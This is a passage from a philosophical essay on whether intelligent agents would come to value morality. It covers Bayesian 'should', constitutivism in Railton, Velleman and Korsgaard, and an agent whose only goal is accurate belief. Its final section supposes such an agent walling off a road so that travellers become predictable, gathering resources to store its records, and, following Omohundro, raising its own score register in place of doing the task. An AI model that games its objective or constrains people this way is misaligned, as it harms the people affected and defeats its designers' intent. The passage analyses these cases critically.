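One reader commented on Garfinkel's post that such claims are shorthand. On this reading, which fits instrumentalism well, "You should update by Bayes' rule" means roughly that doing so will give you the most accurate beliefs and that accurate beliefs are in your interest. Someone can talk about what people should do without believing in irreducible facts about it, just as a physicist can say that two things happened at the same time without believing in absolute simultaneity, and everyone understands that she means something more complicated.

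Garfinkel's notes describe a case that the reply doesn't handle as well. A dying man cares only about pleasure and pain. He can accept a year of certain torture in return for a one-in-a-trillion chance of a trillion years of equally intense pleasure, plus a lollipop. If a year of torture is worth −1, a year of the pleasure 1, and the lollipop a small amount *s*, the offer has an expected value of

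−1 + (1/10¹²) × (10¹² + *s*) = *s*/10¹²,

which is very slightly positive. One decision theorist says that he should accept, because this maximises the expected satisfaction of his desires. Another says that he should refuse, because he will almost certainly suffer for a year and get nothing.

The two theorists agree about the man's desires and every probability. If "should" just meant "would maximise expected satisfaction", the second theorist would be contradicting herself, but she seems to be making an intelligible claim. So even the rule for choosing means to one's ends seems to involve more than facts about which means lead to which ends. An expressivist can say that the theorists favour different rules, and an error theorist can say that neither is right. Garfinkel doubts that expressivists correctly describe what people are doing when they argue about such things. But he doesn't simply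 endorse realism, and he finds Street's evolutionary argument against it very hard to answer.

This is a good objection to anyone who rejects moral facts because they would be normative and then treats Bayes' rule as simply correct. It gives much less support to the hopeful argument. Someone could believe that there are facts about how to weigh risks, and that the man ought to refuse the offer, without believing that it is wrong to want other people to suffer. The objection also doesn't affect Bostrom's argument. He says he focuses on intelligence to predict what different systems would do, and predicting that a machine will gather information doesn't imply that it ought to.

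### Aims built into action

Constitutivists about agency try to justify norms of action without first assuming any normative facts, and they take belief as their model. Railton (1997) observes in *On the Hypothetical and Non-Hypothetical in Reasoning about Belief and Action* that we usually think two people with the same evidence and background beliefs have the same reasons to believe something, however much their goals differ. He asks whether this view has a principled basis, and whether there could be a similar basis for reasons to act that don't depend on a person's particular ends. His arguments use what Velleman calls constitutive considerations about belief and action.

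Railton also notes that action involves belief. A traveller can't choose the left fork in order to reach Larissa without some belief about where it goes. If belief is subject to a standard of truth, then everyone who acts is subject to one norm, whatever they are trying to do. This is a reasonable argument that truth matters to agents as such, although it concerns whether their beliefs are correct, not what they want.

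Velleman thinks that a person whose beliefs are regulated for truth may still not care whether they are true. He compares her to someone who hopes to lose a chess game to a sensitive eight-year-old. The player has to keep making moves that count as playing, so reasons for sacrificing a pawn still apply to him, although he doesn't want to win. Likewise, evidence gives reasons to everyone who is forming a belief on a question, but Velleman says that this leaves open whether to be interested in the truth about that question at all. His account therefore supports step 1 of the hopeful argument but not step 2.

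Velleman then looks for a similar aim in action. Suppose a child knocks a glass off a table and your hand shoots out to catch it before you realise what is happening. The movement has a goal, to save the glass, but it isn't fully your action. If an older child picks up the glass and says "Here, catch!", you may make the same movement deliberately. Velleman suggests that the difference is conscious control. You hold back until you have accepted that you are going to catch the glass, and then catch it partly because you have accepted this. He concludes that action aims at conscious control of what one is doing. He calls this aim autonomy, and thinks that considerations are reasons for acting because of their relevance to it.

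If Velleman is right, every agent has an aim connected with truth. When you accept that you are about to catch the glass, you are trying to accept something true, and you succeed by making it true. But these truths are about your own behaviour, and a torturer who knows what he is doing has them too. Velleman accepts this, and he rejects the ancient view that all action aims at the good, because he thinks someone can pursue an end he regards as bad.

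An aim that every agent shares is therefore likely to be too thin to support morality. If the aim were richer, such as everyone's welfare, many people who seem to be agents would not count as agents. Saying that practical reasoning aims at "what to do" doesn't help either. Velleman compares this to telling someone to hunt for "the quarry" without naming the animal.

In later work, Korsgaard makes a more ambitious argument, which would lead from agency to a recognisably moral value. She argues that people can act for reasons only if they value themselves under some description, such as mother or citizen. They can ask why any of these descriptions should matter, and Korsgaard thinks the only answer that withstands the question is that they are human beings who need reasons to act. So anyone who values anything must value their own humanity, and consistency requires them to value other people's.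 Many critics accept that people must value their own humanity but deny that they must value anyone else's. My pain and yours are equally bad for the person who feels it, but I may have a special concern for mine. Korsgaard replies that reasons are public: one person's reasons can make claims on others, just as the meanings of words are not private to each speaker. But this is close to what the amoralist doubts, and Enoch's shmagent could accept the whole argument and still ask why he should be an agent.

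### An agent that values only accuracy

The hopeful argument is strongest for an agent whose only terminal value is having accurate beliefs. Such an agent would easily satisfy steps 1 and 2, and would have a motive to look for moral truths even if they didn't help it predict anything. Its actions would depend on exactly how it measured accuracy.

Suppose an agent wants as many true beliefs as possible and counts them equally. It can spend an hour calculating a million decimals of pi or doing medical research that has a one-in-ten chance of yielding a thousand truths about a disease. It expects a million truths from the first option and a hundred from the second, so it chooses pi. Treanor would object that a short rule generates all the decimals, so they may contain very little information. But if the agent counts information instead, it can record the position of every grain of sand on a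 beach. It would never have a reason to stop, and like Bostrom's other agents, it would have a reason to acquire more matter and energy to store its records.

Now suppose that the list of questions is fixed, and that the agent wants the lowest possible Brier penalty on them. If a claim has probability *p* and the agent's credence is also *p*, its expected penalty is

*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*).

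This is highest when *p* is 0.5 and falls to 0 only when the claim is certain to be true or certain to be false. The agent can therefore do better by learning more about the world or by making it easier to predict.

Suppose its questions are which way each of 100 travellers will turn tomorrow at the fork near Larissa. It could do the following:

| What the agent does | Penalty per traveller | Total |
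|---|---|---|
| Nothing, with each traveller equally likely to turn either way | 0.25 | 25 |
| Studies the travellers until it is 80 per cent sure of each one, and right to be | 0.16 | 16 |
| Walls off one of the roads, so that everyone takes the other | 0 | 0 |

If building the wall is no harder than the research, the agent builds it. The agent does not care whether the road left open leads to Larissa. Velleman distinguishes accepting a claim because it is true from accepting it in a way that makes it true, and he counts both as attempts to accept the truth. An agent that wants only accuracy has no reason to prefer the first.

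Omohundro describes a cruder shortcut. If a chess robot's goal is to raise the number in the register that counts its victories, it can do so without playing. An agent whose goal was to raise its own accuracy score could do the same. He thinks a designer can avoid this problem by defining the goal as an outcome in the world. That would work here too, since an agent that wanted real accuracy would become less accurate by giving itself a false score. But wanting real accuracy wouldn't save the travellers, because once the wall is up the agent's beliefs about them really are accurate.

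Giving important questions more weight makes the problem worse, because if questions about people's lives count for more than questions about sand, the agent gains more by making people predictable. If it cared only about facts it can't affect, such as which way people turned yesterday, it would leave the fork alone, but it might still take the travellers' carts to build a better archive. And if true belief is good for its own sake, it is hard to see why beliefs about tomorrow should be excluded.

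The agent might also come to believe, correctly, that it is wrong to trap people for the sake of an easy prediction. If moral beliefs don't motivate by themselves, the agent gains one more accurate belief and leaves the wall up. If they do, it has acquired a second terminal value besides truth. So the case doesn't settle whether step 4 is true, but it suggests that caring about truth, even exclusively, would not by itself make an agent take the wall down.

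This agent is a problem for few of the philosophers who think that true belief has final value. Ross thought that virtue and pleasure, as well as knowledge, were good in themselves, and veritists claim only that truth is the one fundamental *epistemic* value. Someone who also cares about the travellers has a reason not to build the wall. Sylvan could add that the agent misunderstands valuing truth, which involves responding to evidence as well as promoting accuracy. But once the wall is up, the agent's beliefs about the travellers fit its evidence perfectly. To explain what it has done wrong, we have to mention something other than truth, such as some travellers' wish to take the other road.
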